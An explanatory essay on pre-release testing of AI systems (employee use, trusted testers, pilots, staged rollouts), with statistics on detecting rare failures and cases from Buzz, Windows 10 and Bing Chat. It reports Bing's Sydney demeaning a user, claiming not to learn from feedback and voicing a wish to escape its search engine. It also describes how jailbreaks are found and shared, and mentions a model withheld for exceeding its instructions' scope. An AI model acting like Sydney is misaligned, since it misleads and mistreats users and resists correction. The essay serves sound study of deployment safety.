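# What AI developers learn from employees, trusted testers and enterprise pilots before public release

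## The channels before launch and what a group of a given size can reveal

Before a company releases a new AI system to the public, it usually lets smaller groups use it, starting with its own employees, then invited outsiders, then perhaps some partner organizations. Software companies worked this way long before chatbots existed. They call the first step dogfooding, which means that employees use their company's product in their daily work before or alongside customers. The practice now matters a great deal for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell as chat assistants, coding tools and a service that other programs can call. Early users' experiences help the developer decide whether to release a model, change it or hold it back.

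How many problems early users can find depends on how many of them there are, how closely they resemble the eventual public, and what reaches the developer when something goes wrong. Some of this can be estimated with simple arithmetic, but the rest is harder to quantify and may well matter more.

### From employees to the public

For AI models, dogfooding is part of internal deployment, which means making a model available for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. Definitions differ on whether a model still counts as internally deployed after launch. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) limits internal deployment to systems that only the developing organization can use, so it ends at launch. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes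 any model that does "privileged tasks" for its developer, such as AI research, model evaluation or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can buy the same model. The broader definition fits the present question better because employees keep finding faults after launch.

Employees take part because the model helps them with their work, and often because the company expects it. They are skilled, have easy access to the people who can fix problems, and can give the model long jobs on real code and real servers. The developer can in principle see everything that happens. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a model it launched in September 2026, OpenAI says it monitors the complete record of an AI agent's steps on each task in internal use, including the model's written reasoning. It also says an alignment evaluation can block a model before staff start using it.

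Employees do not always use the same version that customers will get, though. Stix and colleagues point out that internal versions may run with fewer safeguards. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) mentions "helpful-only" variants, which lack the public product's safety filters, so using them cannot reveal faults in those filters.

Developers next give access to selected outsiders, in what companies call an early-access program. Some are volunteers who want to try the system early, and others are trusted testers whom the developer picked for their expertise. A few may be assigned to red-team the system, which means deliberately trying to make it fail. The developer gets their written comments and, where the terms allow it, logs of their sessions. The public sees less of this evidence. When GPT-6.2 Astra launched in November 2026,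 for instance, Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* relayed early testers' reports of cleaner code, more focused tests and fewer rounds of revision. These reports may all be true, but a developer has little reason to include its testers' complaints in a launch announcement.

An enterprise pilot is an early-access program for organizations under contract. Organizations join because they hope to save money or get ahead of a competitor, though their employees may be using the product only because a manager told them to. What the developer can see depends on the contract. Under zero data retention, the developer keeps no record of the customer's prompts and outputs, so it learns only what the customer chooses to pass on, and an employee's complaint may never get past the customer's own IT department.

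In an A/B test, the developer gives the new version to a small random share of existing users and compares them with the rest. The method's main strength is that random selection, unlike volunteering or handpicking, makes the test group resemble the user base. The developer sees differences in averages, such as ratings or how often people come back, so A/B tests are good at detecting small changes that affect nearly everyone but poor at detecting rare, serious failures. For example, if a service has a million users, a 1% test reaches 10,000 of them. A failure that affects 1 user in 10,000 would then affect about one person in the test, which is too few to noticeably change an average.

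A staged rollout widens access in steps, with a chance to stop between them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra this way, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Developers can widen access by product as well as by number of users. OpenAI first made GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol available in ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and its API on 17 November 2026 (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Six days later, it began to offer a version of Sol for everyday conversation in ChatGPT, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The early users were therefore largely people at work, who would seldom encounter faults that appear only in casual late-night conversation.

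Public deployment is release to anyone who signs up or pays, with no selection by the developer. People use the model for their own purposes, some of them bad. The developer gets an enormous volume of logs, along with ratings, support tickets and, when problems are serious enough, press coverage. Developers treat all this as evidence, so public use of one model informs the decision about the next. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, lists post-release monitoring, investigations of serious incidents and lessons from other deployed models among the sources for its risk assessments.

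### Weeks, months or never

For some time before launch, a frontier model usually has no users except these small groups. Delaney and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 was used internally for roughly six months. They believe this period has since shortened, though its exact length is often unknown outside the company. They give three weeks for GPT-5, but that is how long METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had access before launch, and OpenAI's own testing may have taken longer. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually skilled at finding security flaws, was used internally for about six weeks before it was announced in April 2026. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adds Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to the models that appear to have been used internally first.

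Other models are never released. Stix and colleagues cite TestGen-LLM, a Meta system for writing software tests, which Meta used only on its own Instagram and Facebook platforms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it was not good enough at staying within the scope of its instructions, and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead nearly two months later.

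Developers may keep more models internal in future. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected public release. That is a small sample, but by November 2026 the idea was also under debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources to describe discussions at both companies about reserving future frontier models for internal deployment. Exame notes that neither company has announced such a policy. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is surely right. If a model is never released, employees are the only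 users who can find its faults, and no customers will later correct their impressions.

Outsiders usually do not know how many employees have access to a model before its release. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose the approximate number of employees with access, their seniority and the kinds of tasks they give the model. Without this information, nobody outside the company can begin to work out what a period of quiet internal use could have revealed.

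### From occurrence to action

A developer learns from a failure only if it occurs while someone is using the system, that person notices and reports it, and someone at the developer acts on the report. Some failures are lost at each of these steps.

The prevalence of a failure is the share of users, conversations or tasks in which it occurs. If a failure has a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 users, half of the people who encounter it notice, and a fifth of those who notice report it, then among 3,000 employees, on average 3 would encounter it, 1.5 would notice and 0.3 would report it. Among a million users, those figures would be 1,000, 500 and 100. These rates and group sizes are illustrative.

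An expectation of 0.3 reports means that the developer will most likely receive none. Even if one arrives, the last step, acting on it, is less certain than it would be with a hundred similar complaints, because an engineer who reads a single complaint cannot easily tell a rare fault from a user's misunderstanding.

The chance of noticing a problem varies widely by type, which the single figure of one half doesn't show. Almost everybody notices a crash, but far fewer people notice an invented number in row 340 of a spreadsheet. Users may even be delighted by sycophancy, a model's tendency to please or agree with them at the expense of truth or their own interest.

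Drug regulators and drug companies have the same problem, because they too learn about rare harms mostly from voluntary reports. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends repeating a calculation with the observed number of cases multiplied by up to ten, to allow for under-reporting. The illustrative half and fifth also give a factor of ten. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cites regulatory guidance against using the rate of spontaneous reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs. An absence of reports is even harder to interpret. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of residents answer that they have had no burglary with one where only 10% answer so and the rest don't respond. Burglary might be absent in both, but only in the first is there good reason to think it rare.

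Employees may report far more than a fifth of the failures they notice, and software that checks every trajectory can catch failures they don't notice. If such monitoring caught nine cases in ten, again an illustrative figure, the 3,000 employees would yield 2.7 expected alerts instead of 0.3 expected reports, a ninefold gain with no additional users. Monitoring works only for failures the software can recognize, and because an average of three employees would encounter the failure, no reporting system could deliver more than three true cases on average.

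### The chance of meeting a rare failure

Set noticing and reporting aside for a moment and ask only whether anyone in the group meets the failure. Let each user have the same probability p of meeting it, independently of the others. One user then escapes it with probability 1 − p, and all n users escape it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them meets it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

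If a failure affects 1 user in 10,000, the chance that at least one person in a group of 3,000 encounters it is 1 − 0.9999^3000, or about 26%. The chance of getting at least one report in the earlier example is the same, because a failure that affects 1 user in 1,000 and is reported one time in ten produces a report from 1 user in 10,000.

The next table gives the chance for groups of several illustrative sizes. Its last column shows how prevalent the failure could still be if nobody in the group encountered it.

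| Users | Failure affects 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Upper limit if nobody meets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% | about 1 in 33 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% | 3% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | about 1 in 33,000 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | about 1 in 333,000 |

A group's chance of seeing a failure depends on the expected number of cases, which is the group's size n times the failure rate p. When that number is 0.1, the chance is roughly 10%; when it is 3, the chance is 95%. A group of 3,000 is therefore likely to reveal a failure that affects one user in a thousand, but would probably miss one that is ten times rarer. On a service with a million users, the rarer failure would still affect about a hundred people.

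The last column comes from the rule of three: if a failure has not occurred in n independent trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To derive it, look for the value of p at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With ten users, the exact limit is 26% and 3/n gives 30%. Beyond about thirty users, the difference hardly matters.

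This number is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, and the true rate may be far lower, even zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make side effects that never appeared in a trial look more frequent than they are. It also applies the rule to subgroups, which is perhaps the rule's most useful application in AI testing. If 60 of 3,000 employees use a model in Portuguese and none of them has trouble, the limit for Portuguese speakers is 3/60, or 1 in 20, because the other 2,940 employees don't count toward it.

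The rule also assumes that someone would have known about any failure that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers of medical trials to check any claim of "no serious adverse effects" by asking how thorough the methods of detection were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. If only a tenth of failures are reported, an absence of reports from 3,000 people limits the rate of *reported* failures to 1 in 1,000, but the rate of all failures only to 1 in 100.

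### Many runs by few people

Employees use a model all day, so a developer may prefer to count runs (single conversations or agent tasks) instead of people. Ten million runs without a given failure would, by the rule of three, put its rate below about 1 in 3 million. But the rule holds only if the runs are independent, and one person's runs resemble each other. A programmer makes similar requests in similar wording on the same project, so if one request doesn't trigger the failure, the next probably won't either.

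Statisticians handle this with the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry as much information as many similar trials by the same people. If n now counts runs, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per person and ρ (the Greek letter rho) says how alike one person's runs are. When ρ is 0, each run is as informative as a run by a stranger. When ρ is 1, everything after a person's first run is repetition, and the effective sample size falls to the number of people.

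*Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions*, a paper on experiments with heart cells, gives an example in which a laboratory takes 20 cells from each of 10 rats and ρ is 0.5. The 200 cells count as 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 19, independent cells.

If, for illustration, 3,000 people make ten million runs and ρ = 0.05, each person makes about 3,333 runs, the divisor is about 168, and the ten million runs count as about 60,000 independent ones. The rule of three then puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1 in 20,000 runs, more than a hundred times higher than if all ten million runs were independent. More runs by the same people would barely help. However large m gets, each person's runs count as at most 1/ρ, or twenty, independent runs. The effective sample size therefore can't exceed 3,000 / 0.05 = 60,000, which it has already nearly reached.

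The result depends heavily on ρ, and 0.05 is not a measured value. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 when the groups are teaching programs or clinical sites. The ten million runs would count as about 290,000 independent trials at the low end of that range and 30,000 at the high end. Those values describe different people at one site, and one person's runs could easily be more alike. Even within one group, ρ depends on what is measured. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* estimates separate values for 112 characteristics of the same patients. A fault that depends on somebody's unusual software setup would have a high ρ, because it would affect that person every time or never. A fault that occurs by chance in any conversation would have a ρ near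 zero, so ten million runs would be close to ten million independent trials. The formula was also originally a correction for the precision of averages, so it is only a rough guide for rare failures.

The same reasoning applies to a whole company, because colleagues also resemble each other. They share an employer, a set of tools and often a profession. If a company of 3,000 people is treated as one cluster with a ρ of only 0.01, its staff provide about as much information about the wider public as 97 independent people would. This value of ρ is again illustrative, and estimating the real one requires data from more than one company. Such clustering explains why adding a few dozen people from elsewhere can teach a developer more than another month of use by the same staff.

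### Prompts that almost fail

A test without a single failure still gives some information about future failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that gets a harmless reply today might get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. The chance of a harmful reply is called the prompt's elicitation probability, and a developer can measure it even when every reply so far has been fine.

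Their method uses the ten test prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities to estimate how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows. Plotted as −log(−log p), the points fall roughly on a straight line, which the researchers extend to the number of prompts they expect after launch. They tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the untuned versions of both, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. In forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, the predicted risk was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases.

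Accuracy to within a factor of ten is coarse, but it is still much better than a count of zero failures alone. Across all settings, the forecasts for the single worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error. The models date from 2024, and another model wrote the test prompts. Above all, the method requires the test prompts and the later ones to come from the same distribution, and the misuse experiments simulate attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers. The simple formulas also require an unchanged distribution and attackers who do not adapt, and real launches violate both conditions.

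### Absent users and attackers

To take illustrative numbers, suppose that a failure hits 1 in 100 users who write in a certain language, that 2% of the public writes in it, and that nobody at the company does. The failure then affects 1 in 5,000 people across the public, or about 200 in a million users. The company's 3,000 employees have no chance of encountering it, and 30,000 such employees wouldn't either, but the detection formula gives the 3,000 a 45% chance at that prevalence. Children, people in a mental-health crisis, people with old phones and people who have never read about how chatbots work are also scarce on the staff of an AI company. The formula doesn't account for their absence, because it treats the test group as a random sample of eventual users. Of the channels before full release, only the A/B test comes close to such a sample, and only for a service's existing users.

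The formula also fails when people attack the model deliberately. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give answers its safeguards are meant to block. The right string of words might be so odd that no ordinary user would type it in a billion conversations, so well-meaning employees would have no chance of finding it through normal use. An attacker searches for it by trying something, reading the refusal and adjusting the next attempt. The number of users is then a poor guide to the risk, since one persistent person may be enough, and once that person posts the working prompt online, thousands of others can paste it in.

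## Google Buzz, Windows 10 and Bing Chat: launches that followed large private tests

Long before they had AI models to test, software companies missed problems that affected people outside their test groups. Google tested its social network Buzz on about 20,000 employees and found no problems, but the launch in February 2010 drew an outcry over privacy within a day. Microsoft released two later products with faults that early users had already described. In October 2018 it released a Windows 10 update that deleted some customers' files, a fault volunteer testers had reported. In February 2023 it launched Bing Chat, a chatbot whose hostile replies at least one early user had described on a public forum the previous November.

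### Google Buzz, February 2010

Google built Buzz into Gmail, its email service. Gmail had about 150 million users, according to *Remarks Before Third FTC Exploring Privacy Roundtable* (Harbour, 2010). Harbour was then a commissioner at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law.

A new social network is of little use until people have chosen whom to follow. To spare users that work, Google had each Buzz account automatically follow the people its user emailed and chatted with most. When someone first posted or commented, Google asked them to create a public profile. The profile showed whom they followed and who followed them, unless they found and ticked a box to hide the lists. By default, strangers could therefore get a good idea of whom a Buzz user wrote to most often.

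CNET's *What Google needs to learn from Buzz backlash* (2010) reports that testing began with the design team and spread to increasingly large groups of employees. An unnamed source told CNET that Google had also tested Buzz in its usability lab, where outsiders try unreleased products in secret. Todd Jackson, the product manager for Buzz, told the BBC that Google had tested it only internally. ITPro's *Google admits Buzz flaws, but says no one was hurt* reports that Google had not even offered it to its "Trusted Tester" network of employees' friends and family. If both accounts are right, the few outsiders who tried Buzz before launch did so in the lab. The claims that 20,000 employees tested Buzz and had no problems come from Google itself, and MIT Technology Review's *A Steady Buzz of Changes* (2010) reported them two weeks after the launch.

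Two days after the launch, Jackson (2010) announced in *Millions of Buzz users, and improvements based on your feedback* that tens of millions of people had tried Buzz and written over 9 million posts and comments. He also acknowledged that some users thought Google had made their contacts public without their knowledge.

One woman wrote an anonymous blog about surviving rape and abuse by her husband. MIT Technology Review reported that Buzz automatically gave her followers who included her ex-husband, his friends and people who regularly wrote to the blog's email account. She forwarded that account's mail to her personal address, which is presumably why Buzz counted the blog's correspondents among her frequent contacts. According to the FTC, Google received thousands of complaints, and the contacts that worried people included ex-spouses, patients, students, employers and competitors.

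Google's employees were unlikely to run into this problem. An employee who tries Buzz on a work account will mostly follow colleagues, because those are the people they email most. Publishing that list reveals little, since colleagues generally know who works with whom. The list does harm when it reaches someone the user wants to hide a relationship from. The internal test could have exposed an office romance, but no violent ex-husband or prying competitor could see the list while Google kept Buzz in-house. Using a personal Gmail account would hardly have changed this. Jackson explained that a user's public list of followers showed only people who had already created a public profile, and before launch those would have been mostly other employees.

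This explanation is an inference from how Buzz worked, but Andrew McLaughlin's case supports it. McLaughlin had been Google's head of global public policy and by 2010 was in charge of internet policy at the White House. Laboratorium's *More Proof That Google Buzz Is Unusably Dangerous to Your Privacy* (2010) reported that Buzz made his contacts public and that they included many Google employees. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog then demanded his emails to those employees under freedom-of-information law. eWeek's *Ex-Googler Falls Prey to Wonderful Privacy Flaw of Google Buzz* reported that the list included almost 30 Google employees, among them senior lobbyists and lawyers. If McLaughlin had tried Buzz while he still worked at Google, the same list would not have embarrassed anyone.

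Others attributed Google's oversight to its staff's character. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, described Google employees as sophisticated users who study every setting. Such people would have found the box and ticked it. Lauren Weinstein, who runs a mailing list on privacy, suggested in PRIVACY Forum's *The Google Buzz Launch* (2010) that Google's staff share information so freely at work that they may have forgotten how carefully other people keep parts of their lives separate. Weinstein had no inside knowledge and called this speculation, but he had tried Buzz on launch day and published a warning about its "automatic friends" that same day.

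The number of testers alone probably doesn't explain why Google's private test of Buzz failed to prevent the complaints. Suppose, for illustration, that the "tens of millions" of users were 30 million and the "thousands" of complaints came from 3,000 of them, or 1 in 10,000. By the detection formula, 20,000 randomly chosen users would have had an 86% chance of producing at least one complaint, but on average they would have produced only two. Google would have had to take two complaints from 20,000 testers seriously enough to change a feature it was relying on to fill the new network.

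Many people might well have declined to join Buzz if Google had asked them first. Yahoo had added a very similar network to its email service more than a year earlier and asked people to opt in, but most ignored it, the usability consultant Jared Spool told MIT Technology Review. Joseph Bonneau, a Cambridge researcher who had studied the privacy settings of social networks, thought that prominent warnings would have put people off Buzz altogether. CNET offered three explanations for the failure of the internal test: nobody raised the privacy problem, Google never asked the outsiders in its lab about it, or engineers heard the concerns and dismissed them. Dismissing testers' concerns is a familiar risk, and OpenAI overruled some of its own testers' doubts about GPT-4o in 2025.

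The questions testers answer also matter. Dana Chisnell, an independent researcher, told MIT Technology Review that user studies mostly check mechanical tasks, such as whether people can work out how to add a friend. Buzz would have done very well on that test because it added friends automatically.

Google changed Buzz quickly. On 11 February it made the option to hide the lists more prominent and let users block anyone who followed them. Two days later, in *A new Buzz start-up experience based on your feedback*, Jackson (2010) apologized and announced that Google was replacing automatic following with suggestions that each user had to approve. Google also stopped linking users' public photo albums to Buzz automatically and added a way to switch Buzz off. People who had already joined could change their settings, but many presumably didn't know that they needed to. Google didn't ask existing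 users in general to review their settings until 5 April, eight weeks after launch, in *Confirm your Buzz settings* (Jackson, 2010).

By then the lists had been public for weeks. Bonneau pointed out that Google could not undo the first week's exposure, and Harbour said in her speech that companies cannot run consumer privacy "in beta". Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive, insisted that no one had been hurt. His claim is hard to reconcile with the blogger's account, even if nothing worse happened to her afterwards.

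The FTC announced a settlement with Google on 30 March 2011. It alleged that Google had broken its own privacy policy by using Gmail information for Buzz, its social network, without asking permission, and had misled people about how to stay out. On launch day, Gmail users could choose between "Sweet! Check out Buzz" and "Nah, go to my inbox", but Google enrolled some people who chose the second in certain features anyway. Turning Buzz off did not fully remove people either.

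Under the settlement, Google had to get users' consent before sharing their information in ways that went against its earlier promises. It also had to run a comprehensive privacy program, the first the FTC had required in a settlement, and undergo an independent audit every two years for 20 years. Google did not admit to breaking the law. The commissioners gave final approval by a vote of 4 to 0.

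If the FTC was right about the fault in the "Nah" button, anyone could have found it by declining Buzz and then checking whether they had really stayed out. But people who join a trial of a new product have already agreed to use it, so they have little reason to decline it.

Jackson conceded in an interview that testing among employees "hasn't been sufficient", according to GigaLaw's *Feedback May Prompt More Google Buzz Changes* (2010), and Google considered changing how it tested new features. His colleague Bradley Horowitz drew a different lesson, telling reporters that the right way to build such a product was in dialogue with its users and not "under wraps", according to Silicon UK's *Google Surprised By Negative Backlash Against Buzz*. Horowitz had a point, since employees could not have shown Google what Gmail's users would object to, but Google could have consulted a few thousand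 volunteers before involving tens of millions of people.

### The Windows 10 update of October 2018

Microsoft did have outside volunteers, the members of its Windows Insider program. They install unfinished versions of Windows on their own computers and report problems through an app called the Feedback Hub. They are enthusiasts, so they don't represent all Windows users, but their computers and habits vary far more than those of one company's staff. Microsoft divides them into groups called rings, which get new versions at different times, and the Release Preview ring is normally last.

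Microsoft gave the Windows 10 October 2018 Update to its Release Preview ring on 2 October, the same day it made the update generally available (Microsoft, *Announcing Windows 10 Insider Preview Build 17763*, 2018). Other Insiders had been trying it before then. Within days, some customers found that their personal files had disappeared, and by 6 October Microsoft had stopped distributing the update (Segarra, *Microsoft Suspends Windows 10 Update Rollout After Users Report Deleted Files*, 2018).

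Microsoft explained the cause of the file deletions in *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018). Windows keeps documents, pictures and similar files in standard folders, which users can redirect to another location, such as a second drive when the main one is full. Windows then saves new files there but leaves existing ones in the original folder unless the user moves them. After the April 2018 update, people who had redirected their folders complained about empty duplicates. Microsoft wrote code to remove the duplicates, but combined with another change to the update process, this code deleted the original folders even when they still contained files.

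Some people who lost files may not have known that they had redirected a folder. An early version of OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service, redirected the documents or pictures folder when users turned on automatic saving, but left existing files in the old location. The risk from the update depended on how someone had set up their computer, perhaps years before, so a tester without redirected folders could use the new version for months without losing a file.

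Microsoft said that users had reported data loss in 1 in 10,000 installations. This figure counts reports from the first two days, when only people who clicked "check for updates" could get the new version. The true rate could have been higher, because the update deleted files from folders that their owners had stopped using, and some of those owners may not have looked there for weeks. At the reported rate, a random group of 30,000 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one case. Microsoft did not say in its account how many Insiders had installed the update, but the Insider program was evidently large enough to include at least one case, because some of its members had reported losing files.

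Insiders had reported the deleted files months before the release, and Microsoft had apparently ignored them, according to bit-tech's *Windows 10 October 2018 Update fixed, Microsoft claims* (2018). Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped* gave a more forgiving explanation. The Insiders didn't know that redirected folders were to blame, so they wrote only that Windows had deleted their files. Microsoft confused the fault with a different one and did not deal with the new reports right away. Only the last step in the chain from occurrence to action had failed.

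A company can easily miss a report of this sort if it pays most attention to the problems that the most people mention. Suppose a million volunteers try an update, 1 in 10,000 loses files, and half of those people report it. Microsoft would get 50 reports. If an ugly icon bothers 1 in 100 and a tenth of them report it, Microsoft would get 1,000 reports, and the icon would rank far above the lost files in a list sorted by volume. These figures are illustrative, but Microsoft's remedy implies that it saw a similar problem. On 9 October it added a field to the Feedback Hub where users could indicate a fault's impact and severity, which it expected to help it notice serious problems "even when feedback volume is low".

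With the new field, someone would probably have noticed the reports sooner. But engineers could not have used it to tell that two faults with similar symptoms had different causes. To find that out, someone had to contact a few of the affected users or examine their computers. The field also loses its value if everybody marks their own complaint as severe.

Microsoft sent the repaired update to Insiders first, this time including the Release Preview ring, and said it would study their feedback and diagnostic data before releasing it more widely. It offered free help with recovering files but could not promise success. Another repair followed a week later. According to Neowin's *Microsoft releases Windows 10 build 17763.107 to Insiders* (2018), the second release then seemed ready until users reported a serious problem with extracting files from ZIP archives. Microsoft gave Insiders yet another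 version to test, relying on much the same sort of people as before to find faults but now waiting for their feedback.

The slow rollout also limited the damage. Microsoft stopped it after two days, when it had offered the update only to people who went looking for it. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, about 10,000 people would have lost their files if the update had been installed a hundred million times.

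### Bing Chat, 2022 and 2023

Bing Chat followed a much longer and more obscure test. Microsoft had code-named an earlier chatbot Sydney, and a spokesperson told Matsakis (2023) that the company began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 (*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*). Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft* (2023), citing The Verge, dated the tests of Sydney to 2021. Digital Trends relayed an account of a trial in India and Indonesia between November 2022 and January 2023. These dates may well refer to different versions. None of the accounts gave the number of testers.

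On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had called her "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) found the post still online three months later, but added a caveat about verifying the exchange. According to The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023), a user who asked how to give feedback received the reply that Sydney was perfect and did not learn from feedback. Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely.

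The Microsoft representative who answered questions on the forum did not understand the complaint and, Matsakis reported, asked whether it concerned Bing. A support agent may never have heard of an experimental chatbot being tested in a few countries, and the forum seems to have been a poor way to reach the people who built it. After the launch, Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". He later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

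Parakhin's first statement is also hard to reconcile with The Star's report that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to stop aggressive replies, some of which dated back to November. Perhaps the engineers making these changes knew about complaints that had never reached him. Either way, the reporting system had already lost at least one clear warning, so an executive could not safely treat a lack of complaints as evidence of good behavior.

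Microsoft opened a preview of the new Bing on 7 February 2023. Microsoft (2023) presented it as a better search engine, with a chat feature, that could answer complex questions ordinary search handles badly. Microsoft chose who could join, but the preview soon had users in 169 countries, and many wanted to see how the chatbot would respond to other topics. One was the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose. Fortune described his conversation, in which the chatbot used the name Sydney and generated statements that it wanted to escape the search engine and was in love with him.

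About a week after the launch, Microsoft gave its own explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*. It wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or not in the tone Microsoft wanted. Microsoft believed that very long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages.

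Both explanations make sense for a chatbot that composes each reply from the conversation so far. An argument influences the next reply, and one strange answer makes another more likely. A person who asks for a restaurant and leaves ends the conversation before this can happen. Microsoft reported that some people had chatted for two hours, and admitted that it hadn't "fully envision[ed]" people using Bing for general exploration and social entertainment.

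The same post reported that users had given a thumbs up to 71% of the answers they rated. Rating answers separately is a poor way to detect a conversation that goes wrong after an hour, even if the figure was accurate.

On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day (OnMSFT, *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session*, 2023). A turn is one question and its reply. There had been no limit before then, according to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic and Bing discarded the earlier conversation, so long arguments could no longer build up.

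Microsoft justified the limit with its own usage data, which showed that the vast majority of people found their answer within 5 turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Even if those messages include Bing's replies, such conversations contained about 25 questions or more, well above the 15 at which Microsoft had seen trouble. So at least about 1 conversation in 100 was long enough to be risky. A random sample of 300 conversations from the preview would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of that length, although many long conversations presumably stayed friendly. A small test could have found the problem if its participants had behaved like the people who joined in February.

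The limit also stopped long conversations that were going well, and Microsoft soon relaxed it. By 8 March users could have 10 turns per session and 120 per day, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023), and Microsoft later tested limits of 20 and 200. The company also let users choose between more precise and more creative answers.

Matsakis argued that Microsoft's executives should have expected chatbots to misbehave, especially when users provoke them. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn a Twitter chatbot less than a day after releasing it, because it was posting racist abuse. The November complaint makes the executives' surprise harder to excuse. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, thought the replies in that forum thread showed all the misbehavior that became notorious in February. Microsoft replied that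 Sydney had used earlier models, which is a fair reason not to treat the two as the same product. But similar hostility from a predecessor was a good reason to test the successor for it, preferably by having a few people hold two-hour adversarial conversations with it.

Microsoft could also argue that the preview had worked as intended. It had described the launch as a preview, limited who could join, and identified and limited the problem within ten days. The company wrote that it could not develop such a product "solely in the lab". This defense is stronger for Bing than it would be for Buzz, because Microsoft could stop most of the trouble by ending the conversation.

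### What more testers would have changed

Recruiting ten times as many employees would have done little for Google, because they would have added more colleagues to the test but not contacts such as estranged spouses. The Trusted Testers would have been an improvement, but they were friends and relatives of employees and might have known mostly each other on Buzz. Google needed testers with personal Gmail accounts and complicated lives, and someone to ask them how they felt about the list on their profile. Chisnell said a good population for this sort of testing was very difficult to find.

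People had already told Microsoft that files were going missing in Windows, and an engineer who worked through those reports for a day could have done more good than another million volunteers. More volunteers would have filed more reports, perhaps eventually too many to overlook, but that would have been an inefficient way to draw attention to a problem Microsoft had already been told about.

Bing Chat is the hardest of the three to classify. Microsoft blamed unforeseen use, and the length of the February conversations supports this. But an early user had reported the hostile replies, just as the Insiders had reported their missing files. A larger trial using the same support forum might only have produced more puzzled answers from support staff. Microsoft needed testers who would use the chatbot as a companion or an opponent, and a way for their complaints to reach the people working on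 the model.

The consequences of finding these problems after public release differed even more than their causes did. Microsoft could impose a turn limit on every Bing user within a day. It could stop offering a Windows update just as fast, but couldn't guarantee that users would recover their lost files. Google could correct its default for the next person to join Buzz, but couldn't take back whatever the blogger's ex-husband had already seen.

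## Anthropic's jailbreak tests of 2024 and 2025: invited attackers and an open contest

Anthropic has tested one of its safeguards on people who wanted it to fail, whereas most of the people who tried Buzz, the Windows update and Bing Chat before launch wanted the product to work. In 2024 it invited a few hundred attackers, and in February 2025 it let anyone try. The invited attackers found no jailbreak that worked on all the target questions, but one team in the open contest found one within a week. The two tests differed in so many other ways that openness may have had little to do with the different results.

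The adversarial pressure in a jailbreak test depends on how many people attack, how long they keep at it, what they stand to gain and whether they share what they find. The number of people is often not the most important factor.

### What counted as a break

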